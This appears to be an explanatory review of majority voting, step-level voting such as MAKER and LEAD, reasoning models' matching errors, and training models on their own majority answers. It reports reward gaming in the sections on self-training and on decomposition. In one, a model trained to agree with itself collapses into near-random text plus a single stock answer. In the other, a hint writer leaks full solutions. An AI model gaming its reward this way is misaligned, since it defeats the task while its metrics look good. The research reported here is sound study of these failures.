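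Bahuguna had the same problem when trying to extend the GPQA test to reasoning models. In a small trial, Qwen3.5-9B reached its limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens without giving an answer. Switching off its trained reasoning helped, but 29% of its responses were still cut off at 6,144 tokens. Bahuguna did not score the run because the finished samples were disproportionately short. Discarding unfinished answers can therefore bias a vote even if the software extracts the remaining answers correctly.

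### Telling the causes apart

The right response to a failed vote depends on its cause.

| Cause | Example | Effect of more samples | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong modal answer | Bahuguna's GPQA test | Makes the wrong result more certain | A better model, new information or an outside check |
| Shared bias in reading the input | Byerly and Khashabi's document test | Repeats the bias | Rearranging or shortening the input |
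| Too few samples | Possibly Yang and colleagues' three-vote test | Helps if the modal answer is correct | A larger vote |
| Answers cut off or misread | Rathva's mathematics test | Adds more unusable votes | A higher token limit and better answer extraction |

The causes can overlap, since a shared bias can make a wrong answer the most common one. Some are easier to detect than others. A user can check whether each response finished, and can rearrange a long prompt to see whether the answer changes. But the vote count may look the same whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

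## Do errors build up across steps, and can voting at each step stop them?

If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds 90.4% of the time, a hundred-step task 36.6%, and a thousand-step task 0.004%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to find the longest task a model can complete with a given success rate s. Solving p^n = s gives n = ln s / ln p. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693, although their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than one percentage point.

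In the letter-joining test, least-to-most prompting scored 74.0% on twelve-word lists and chain of thought scored 31.8%. The twelfth roots of those scores imply success rates of 97.5% and 90.9% per word. The scores on four-word lists imply higher rates, 98.5% and 95.8%, so a constant p is only an approximation. It is a fairly good one for least-to-most prompting when p is measured per call. The first call covers two words, so a twelve-word list takes 11 calls, and the implied rate per call stays between 97% and 98% at every length tested. The chain-of-thought rate falls as lists get longer by either count, perhaps because that prompt has the model join all the letters at once.

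The product rule needs the success rate of each step given that all earlier steps were right. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits that hold even when errors at different steps are related. The chance that the whole chain is right is at most the success rate of its weakest step and at least 100% minus the sum of the steps' error rates. For ten steps at 99%, that chance is between 90% and 99%, and it reaches 99% if the same runs fail at every step.

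Multiplying success rates also gives the wrong answer if the list of steps is incomplete. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4 list intermediate results for 354 mathematics problems, then tested six models on each result alone and on the whole problem. On 33–48% of problems, depending on the model, the model could find every intermediate result but never solved the whole problem, even with all those results in its prompt. Removing likely grading errors reduced this to 24–37%. The researchers had picked problems on which one model showed this pattern, and they counted a result as found if at least one of eight attempts was correct. Their separate tests left out the final step, which combines the results into an answer, and many of the failures may have happened there.

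### When a later step can catch a mistake

The product rule assumes that nothing repairs an error. Least-to-most prompting nearly meets this assumption on the letter task. The model can still see the words, so it could notice a dropped letter, but the worked examples only show it how to extend the previous answer. If a step receives only the previous result, the model cannot check that result.

Agents may fail to correct a mistake even when they have evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents share a task. The median first mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 31% of the runs, but no response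 removed the faulty information.

Every run in that sample had failed, so the figures do not show how often agents catch their mistakes. The annotation was also done by a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. *MASIF* (2026) looked instead at intermediate errors that multi-agent systems had absorbed. In 20.3% of cases, the agent that made the error recognised and repaired it in the same turn or the next, and in another 14.3% it found a way around the error. Some other errors did no harm only because an agent abandoned the action or got lucky.

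### Error rates that rise along the way

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But for the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fewer than half of the runs were still error-free by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the error-free share would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

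The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored only the latest addition, so the models were not penalized for a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on turn 100. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

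For such models, the product rule overestimates accuracy if p is estimated from the first few steps. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This is possible here because the latest total contains all the earlier information required for the next turn. Telling the model to recheck its total on every turn had mixed results, because rechecking used up the context window and introduced new errors.

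Qwen3 models with trained reasoning switched on did not have the problem, even when every answer in their history was wrong. In a separate test, models had to add many numbers in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which by the product rule implies about one error per 10,000 additions. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 432.

### MAKER: a vote at every step

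Self-consistency takes one vote, on the final answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, take a vote on every step instead. Their system, MAKER, repeats the same procedure until the task is finished:

1. Software asks the model to carry out one step. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the previous action and the current state of the task, but no other history.
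2. The model replies with an action and the state that results from it. Software discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging.
3. Software keeps sampling replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning state goes into the prompt for the next step.

Their formula for the chance of success assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong replies to a step agree. Each vote then raises the correct answer's lead by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, and voting ends when the lead reaches k or −k. Every sequence of votes that ends in a correct decision has a mirror image that ends in a wrong one, with right and wrong votes swapped. The mirror image has k more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance of deciding one step correctly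 is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of deciding all n steps correctly is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−n).

To complete the whole task with probability t, MAKER needs a lead of

k = ln(t^(−1/n) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

For long tasks, this is close to ln(n / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)), so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, the required k rises by one each time the number of steps grows 99-fold. The table applies the formulas to a task of one million steps and a target of 90%.

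| Success rate per reply | Lead needed | Chance of completing the task | Chance with a lead one smaller | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 36.7% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 99.0% | 35.7% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 97.7% | 81.1% | 10.0 |

Without voting, a model with a 99.9% success rate would make about a thousand errors in a million steps.

Aksu's bounds give the same logarithmic growth for majority votes of a fixed size. When p is above one half, the chance that a majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of votes. Across n steps, the chance of any error is at most n times as large, so the number of votes per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. But a fixed-size vote uses as many votes on easy steps as on doubtful ones. At p = 0.99, reaching the 90% target would take nine votes on every step, compared with MAKER's average of about four.

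### Why voting on long blocks costs so much more

The model could instead carry out b steps in each call, with the vote taken on the whole block. But a reply is then correct only if all b steps are right, which happens with probability p^b. At p = 0.99, about one reply in 23,000 gets a block of 1,000 steps entirely right. The wrong replies contain errors in different places, so they rarely match each other, and no answer pulls ahead in the vote.

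Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as proportional to

n · k / (p^(b−1) · (2p − 1)).

The factor p^(b−1) makes the compute required grow exponentially with the length of the block. With p = 0.99 and k held fixed, blocks of ten steps need 9% more compute than single steps, blocks of 100 need 2.7 times as much, and blocks of 1,000 need about 23,000 times as much. Short blocks therefore add little compute when the model is accurate. The estimate favours long blocks because it assumes that only one wrong version of each block competes with the correct one.

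This calculation applies when every step is part of the answer, as in a list of moves, but not when a vote compares only final answers.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks, but their success rates fell to zero as the number of disks rose.

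The team first measured error rates on a random sample of steps. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models they compared. They set k = 3 for a target of 95%. According to the formula, this is enough if the model gets at most about 0.36% of steps wrong. They sampled the first reply to each step at a temperature of 0 and the others at 0.1, and automatically discarded replies longer than 750 tokens.

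MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle without an error. The first three rounds of voting settled the vast majority of steps, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially. Accepting the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved it.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, which was not quite true in the run. In preliminary tests, two separate passes over 10,000 random steps produced no step that was wrong both times, but that sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle and would probably have missed a few dozen troublesome steps. In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two replies were both wrong. They expected at most one or two if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. They found many more when they allowed long replies and used software that repaired bad formatting. Discarding the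 suspect replies removed some of these repeated errors, but not all. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. Software lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the printed examples of wrong replies, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The two competing wrong answers proposed this same move but recorded the resulting state differently, so the vote counted them separately. If the software had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes. In extra samples taken afterwards, the correct answer kept pulling ahead, so it was the most common answer on this step, but by a much smaller margin than usual.

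MAKER's formatting check also rejected any state that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it worked as a simple verifier for this puzzle. Voting, by contrast, only repeats the same call. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which develops a theory of agents that certify one another's work, identifies a similar structure in MAKER but describes its voting as random redundancy.

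### Carrying out a plan and making one

Every prompt in the run contained a strategy that determines each move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. A few lines of code implementing the same rule would solve the puzzle almost instantly. The developers also knew the steps and their correct answers in advance, so they could measure p before choosing k. The run therefore shows very reliable execution but provides no evidence about planning.

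Meyerson and colleagues anticipated the objection about code, replying that they wanted to study whether a system built on language models can follow instructions over very many steps, not to obtain solutions to the puzzle. To the objection that most real tasks tolerate a few errors, they answer that a zero-error standard exposes rare faults that a looser one would hide, and that some safety-critical work requires it. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the result extends to tasks where someone first has to work out the steps. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and names planning as the next stage.

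In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, GPT-4.1 mini had to work out the steps itself. To multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, it proposed ways to split each problem in two, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit problem right and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above the same model working alone. There are familiar ways to split up multiplication, though, so this is much easier than finding the steps of an unfamiliar task.

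Other results for voting at each step are weaker. Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running-total task with Gemma 3 12B, sampling enough direct answers per turn to use as many tokens as a chain of thought. Voting improved the results only marginally, much less than writing out the reasoning did. One possible reason is that every sample on a turn was generated from the same history, including any mistakes, whereas MAKER's calls receive only the current state. The experiment did not separate the effect of shared history from the difficulty of answering without written reasoning.

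### When a few steps are hard

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested voting at each step on a less regular puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of n red and n blue checkers has one empty cell between the colours, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for 13 checkers of each colour. The prompt again supplied the strategy, and voting continued until one answer led by three votes, as in MAKER. The table shows how often each method, including their own, LEAD, completed the puzzle.

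| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One reply per step | Vote at each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
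| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Length alone cannot explain these results, because GPT-5.2 with voting did far better on the 288-move puzzle than on the 195-move one. Pushkin and Abbé found that error rates were near zero on most steps, but on some the models were wrong more than half the time. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by comparison, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step.

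Suppose the model is always right except on a single step, where it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. By MAKER's formula, voting with k = 3 gets that step right, and so completes the whole task, 23% of the time. Raising k to 8 lowers this to 4%. In a task of 195 steps, the model's average success rate per step would still be 99.7%, which would hide the problem.

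LEAD is meant to make the correct answer more common on hard steps by changing where the model starts. It first samples several single-step replies and accepts their answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight-move sequences, some starting from the current state and others from the one before it. Software keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made, then uses them to vote on the next move. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour, the model was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

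The method has limits. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's single-step replies agreed on a wrong answer so often that requiring 17 matching replies would have left almost no successful runs, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number to 70. With Qwen3-235B, ordinary voting beat LEAD by 100% to 84% on one puzzle size. LEAD also used about 7 million tokens per solution with o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting at each step. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so switching between models might also help.

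The comparison did not include MAKER's red-flagging, which Pushkin and Abbé doubt would catch errors a model makes consistently and confidently. But most errors on the hardest steps they printed were miscounts. O4-mini dropped a red checker from a long row, and GPT-5.2 added a blue one, so the board came out the wrong length. A parser that counted checkers, as MAKER's parser counted disks, would reject those replies before the vote. Counting would not catch every mistake, since the wrong answers at step 10,241 of Towers of Hanoi contained all 20 disks.

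## Do models trained to reason still gain from these methods?

A reasoning model rechecks its steps and breaks up problems without being told to, so voting and decomposition have fewer errors to fix. It still makes mistakes, and voting corrects fewer of them when the samples tend to give the same wrong answer.

### One model with reasoning on and off

A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them is a poor test. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a better test, because a setting in the prompt turns their long reasoning on or off without changing their parameters. Bahuguna tried this kind of comparison, but the company hosting the model ignored the setting.

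Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500, AIME, GPQA Diamond, AMC (a mathematics competition easier than AIME) and MMLU-Pro (a general test with ten options per question). Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

For one question, let n be the number of wrong samples and n_a the number that give a particular wrong answer a. The chance that two wrong samples picked at random match is

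C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers.

Althoubi's collision index, C, is the fraction of pairs of wrong samples for a question that give the same answer. If five of eight samples are wrong and give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. Althoubi averages C over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
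|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The comparisons are not fully independent, though, because they involve only two models.

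The two modes also get different questions wrong. With reasoning on, a model has fewer questions with at least two wrong samples, and those are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 12 percentage points. Some of these comparisons are small (about 20 questions for each model on MATH-500). Only three of the nine increases are statistically clear on their own, so the evidence comes from the index rising in all nine.

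Althoubi also found fewer distinct answers with reasoning on. On MATH-500, for example, the smaller model gave 339 instead of 522. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers anyway.

One plausible explanation is that writing a long chain of thought helps the model correct occasional slips, which tend to produce different wrong answers, but not misunderstandings, which recur. Althoubi did not test this. Both modes use the same trained parameters, so the comparison shows the effect of writing a long chain rather than the effect of the training that taught the model to write one.

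### Why voting still helps

If wrong answers match more often, voting should help less. The raw gains on MATH-500 seem to confirm this.

| Model | One sample | Vote of eight | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
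| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

With reasoning on, voting gained about a third as many points, but there were only about a third as many errors to remove, so the share removed was nearly the same in both modes. Althoubi also tested two Olmo reasoning models and two Gemma models without trained reasoning. Across the four reasoning and four non-reasoning entries, voting removed an average of a quarter of the errors in each group. An earlier version of the paper treated the threefold difference in points as a real effect, but Althoubi withdrew that claim.

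Althoubi attributes this to two opposite effects of reasoning on voting. When most samples are right, the vote is almost always right, however the errors are distributed. Matching errors matter on questions where fewer than half the samples are right, and reasoning makes such questions rarer. Across the ten comparisons, the average share of these questions fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The drop was largest on the competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 80% to 17% on AIME but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA Diamond.

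Matching errors do seem to make voting less accurate on the remaining questions. When at least one sample was right but fewer than half were, the correct answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. However, each reasoning model had only 47 to 107 such questions, and the difference could be due to chance. It is therefore reasonable to think that the two effects roughly cancel, but the test did not establish this.

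Reasoning models can still benefit from voting when the questions are hard enough for them to make errors. On harder tests, they sometimes gained more than other models. Voting over eight answers added an average of 9.2 points on AIME for the four reasoning models and 4.7 for the four others. On GPQA Diamond, it added 5.3 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others.

However, Qwen3-8B did better on MATH-500 with one long answer than with a vote among eight short ones, and it used fewer tokens. The long answers averaged about 5,300 tokens each, and 94.8% were right. Eight short answers took about 9,600 tokens, and the vote among them was right 89.4% of the time.

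### Weighting the votes by confidence

Althoubi found no clear gain over plain counting in the 280 tests of weighted voting mentioned earlier, which applied seven methods to eight models and five benchmarks. Six of the methods each used one signal, such as the probability the model gave its answer, the length of the response or the number of hedging words like "maybe", and the seventh combined all six signals.

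Of 280 tests, about 14 should pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone. Only five did, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests. When the weighted and plain votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. But they differed in only 1.5% of cases, so even if that advantage is real, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to accuracy.

In the combined method for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer counted as a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was off, but of an error when it was on. A weighting rule tuned in one mode could therefore make results worse in the other. These tests did not cover methods that discard low-confidence samples, as Fu and colleagues' method does.

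### When one answer is nearly always right

Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that sampling many answers has become wasteful for strong models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one chain of thought, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Sampling fifteen chains used about 15 times as many tokens as sampling one.

Loo describes this as a gain of only 1.6 points, but the error rate fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, so the extra samples removed four fifths of the errors. Which figure matters depends on how serious an error would be. Over 10,000 similar problems, sampling 15 chains each would prevent about 160 errors and require 140,000 extra chains, or 875 per error prevented. Sampling three chains each would prevent about 120 errors, with 167 extra chains per error prevented. That may be far too much computation for sorting documents but worthwhile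 for a calculation that an engineer will build on.

These figures rest on very few errors. Loo tested a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 250 questions but does not say how many Pro answered. If Pro also answered 250, its errors fell from five to one, which could be chance. If it answered the full 500, they fell from ten to two. A language model graded the answers, and a couple of grading mistakes would change the result noticeably.

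Loo also used a second model instead of a vote count. The model read all the chains and picked the most consistent answer, much as in universal self-consistency. It might detect a faulty step that a count would ignore, or it might misidentify the most common answer. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 rose until about 10 chains and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the fall to stray wrong chains, but a few of these rarely change a plain count. The second model may instead have been less accurate with so much text, a problem Chen and colleagues also suspected.

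On HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, 20 chains improved Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points. On 250 questions, that is one extra correct answer.

### Training models to split tasks

There is less evidence on whether decomposition helps reasoning models. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 reasoning models that had to use tools, meaning outside functions that look up or change information. The models handled single requests well but did poorly in longer conversations that needed several dependent calls.

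To find out why, the researchers sorted the steps in Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains into four types: splitting up the task, revising errors, checking results and drawing inferences. Compared with its chains on MATH-500, the model's chains in the long conversations contained very little splitting and a great deal of revising. The researchers call this "lazy reasoning" because the model writes a lot without organising the work.

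They then gave the models an explicit breakdown of each task to follow step by step, an approach they took from least-to-most and decomposed prompting. They report significant gains in the long conversations. This is direct evidence that a reasoning model can still benefit from a decomposition it is given. But the researchers split the tasks by hand, so the result does not show that the models could find a good split themselves. Tool use also differs from a self-contained mathematics problem, because the model must often wait for the result of one call before making the next.

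The method that gives the paper its name, D-CORE, trains the model to do the splitting:

1. The model receives a task together with a correct sequence of tool calls, and lists the sub-tasks that lead to it.
2. The model works through each sub-task. Software joins the pieces into one long chain of thought and discards any that do not match the correct sequence.
3. The researchers train the same model on about 40,000 of these chains, so that it learns to split tasks without seeing the solution.
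4. Reinforcement learning follows, with an added incentive for varied output, because after the third step the model gave almost the same response every time.

On a standard test of tool use, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in long conversations from 33.0% to 63.8%, and Qwen3-14B's from 36.6% to 67.4%, but accuracy on one group of single-request tests fell by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Another method that used reinforcement learning without the splitting stage left the two models at 26.8% and 35.8%, which suggests the splitting stage was important. Learning to split tasks is not the only way to improve in long conversations, though, since xLAM2-8B, a model built specifically for tool use, reached 69.1%.

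*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* trained a model, called the decomposer, to write sub-questions, and rewarded it if a second model then solved the problem in at least one of several attempts. The decomposer learned to write short sub-questions that served as general hints, usually about two per problem. For a problem about students in two clubs, it asked how to apply set theory and how to set up the equations.

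When the researchers dropped a formatting rule and rewarded the decomposer for the second model's average accuracy, the decomposer wrote out the full solution, including the answer. Any test of decomposition carries this risk, since "sub-questions" that contain the solution will raise accuracy without showing that splitting the problem helps.

Adding the hints to the prompt improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Training it with hints on every problem worked well for about 100 steps, but the model then came to rely on them and stopped improving. Training worked better when the model received hints only on problems it usually failed and was trained to reproduce the resulting solutions without them. This raised its average score over eight mathematics tests from 20.9% to 26.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With three other models,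 the advantage was only about one percentage point.

### Using votes as training labels

Voting can also be part of training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning normally needs questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the known answer with a majority vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

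1. The model answers an unlabelled question 64 times.
2. Software takes the most common answer as the label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. Training on 32 of the responses makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The process then repeats with the updated model, so the labels can improve as the model does. "Test-time" in the name means that the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

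Single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 51.7% to 69.2% for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained to reason. On GPQA Diamond, changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9.

Training a model on votes can make its single answers more accurate than the original vote. On AMC, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat the original model's 16-sample vote by more than 20 points.

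Much of this improvement may have come from learning to finish a response and state an answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the same small model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems were the longest, averaging about 2,300 tokens, and the 3,072-token limit probably cut off many of them. After training, it averaged about 620 tokens on the easiest problems and solved 71.2% of them. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B less well because its limit was 32,768 tokens.

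### Why wrong labels can still give correct rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024 with its majority answers as labels, only 37% of the labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from the label, even though the label is also wrong.

Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten samples contain one 7, two 4s and seven other wrong answers that are all different. The most common answer, 4, becomes the label. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, because the seven other wrong answers rightly receive 0. But the two wrong 4s are rewarded and the correct 7 is not. A high share of correct rewards can therefore overstate how well the training signal favours the right answer.

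Lucky hits also depend on wrong answers differing from one another. At the start of training, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's responses. If long reasoning makes errors match more often, as Althoubi found, training on a wrong label will reward more of those errors.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most probable answer pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, whether or not it is correct. On the fact-checking question where GPT-3.5 gave the same wrong answer in 56% of samples, such training would tend to make the model give that answer every time. It would remove the 34% of samples that were correct, which ordinary voting leaves for a verifier to find.

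*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of wrong labels. One is chance, since a less common answer can win the vote when there are too few samples. The other is that the model's most common answer is itself wrong, which generally can't be detected without outside information. Their method addresses only the effects of chance, by making training more cautious on questions where the vote is unreliable.

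### When a model learns to agree with itself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers for much longer, using separate training problems. At first the model improved about as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. On two of the three problem sets, its best score matched the best score from training on correct answers.

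On the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the rewards jumped. The model had begun to respond to almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. Since the reward measures only agreement, giving one answer to everything earns the maximum score. The model also collapsed on an easier set when trained for more than two passes through the problems.

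Three changes helped:

- Stopping early worked well, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test. Checking against correct answers for 1% of the problems was enough to find that point.
- Taking all the labels from the original model, without updating them, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. The size of the original majority was enough to pick these out, so this needed no correct answers.

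Other researchers have had mixed results. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reported that training on majority answers led to a sharp decline in the performance of all three Qwen models tested. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that this training helped only models with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps. A small Llama model also failed at first, but learned from majority answers once the researchers trained it on written-out reasoning. Further training on mathematical text beforehand increased the gain.

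Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through training for three models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. The models could already solve another 44.5%, and training mainly made them more consistent on those.

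Most of the damage occurred in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems. Among problems it ended up failing, the correct answer won nearly 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Once a wrong answer dominated the votes, the model rarely returned to the correct one. The stronger Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on only 0.8% of the problems.

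Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. The majority answer to a problem tends to change often while the correct answer can still win, and stops changing once one answer dominates. Their remedy reduces rewards while the label is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers and skips many updates on problems where a contested answer has taken over. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over four tests from 42.3% to 45.5%, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6% to 59.7%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a tool to check answers before the vote decides the label. Unlike the warning sign, a tool can expose a wrong answer that is popular from the start.

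### Parallel attempts in products

Some commercial reasoning models run several lines of reasoning at once, so their users may already be getting something like self-consistency. According to Doshi (2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*), Google's Deep Think mode uses "parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". Google offered it to subscribers of its most expensive plan. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-pro was its ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model with extra parallel computation for each answer.

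Neither description specifies how the system arrives at the answer it shows. It could count matching answers, have a model pick the best attempt, or combine parts of several attempts. This matters to users because only counting would produce an agreement rate that the company could show them.

The published scores do not isolate the benefit of parallel attempts either. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, but it could run code as well as make parallel attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.6% for the February 2026 version of Deep Think, which belongs to a newer model generation. Isolating the benefit would require testing one model with and without parallel attempts while keeping its tools the same.

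## How much compute do the methods use, and how much can be saved?

In self-consistency sampling, the model generates many complete answers, which it can do in parallel. In least-to-most prompting, the model generates about as much text as one complete answer, but it must process the prompt again for every sub-question and answer the sub-questions in order.

### Counting tokens and delay

A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens because the model has to run once for each output token but can process the whole input in parallel.

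Self-consistency with N samples generates about N times as many output tokens as a single sample. All N samples use the same prompt, so a server with prompt caching can process it once and reuse the result.

For least-to-most prompting, let m be the number of sub-questions, P the length of the prompt that every solving call shares, and a the length of each answer. Call number i reads those P tokens plus the i − 1 answers before it. Over all m calls, the model reads

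mP + a·m(m − 1)/2

tokens and writes ma. The formula leaves out the text of the sub-questions, which is usually short.

With P = 1,000, a = 100 and m = 5, the model reads 6,000 tokens and writes 500. The table assumes that the decomposition call adds 1,000 input tokens and a 100-token output list, and that an ordinary chain of thought takes 500 tokens. The last column counts each output token as five input tokens, a ratio chosen only for illustration.

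| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in input tokens |
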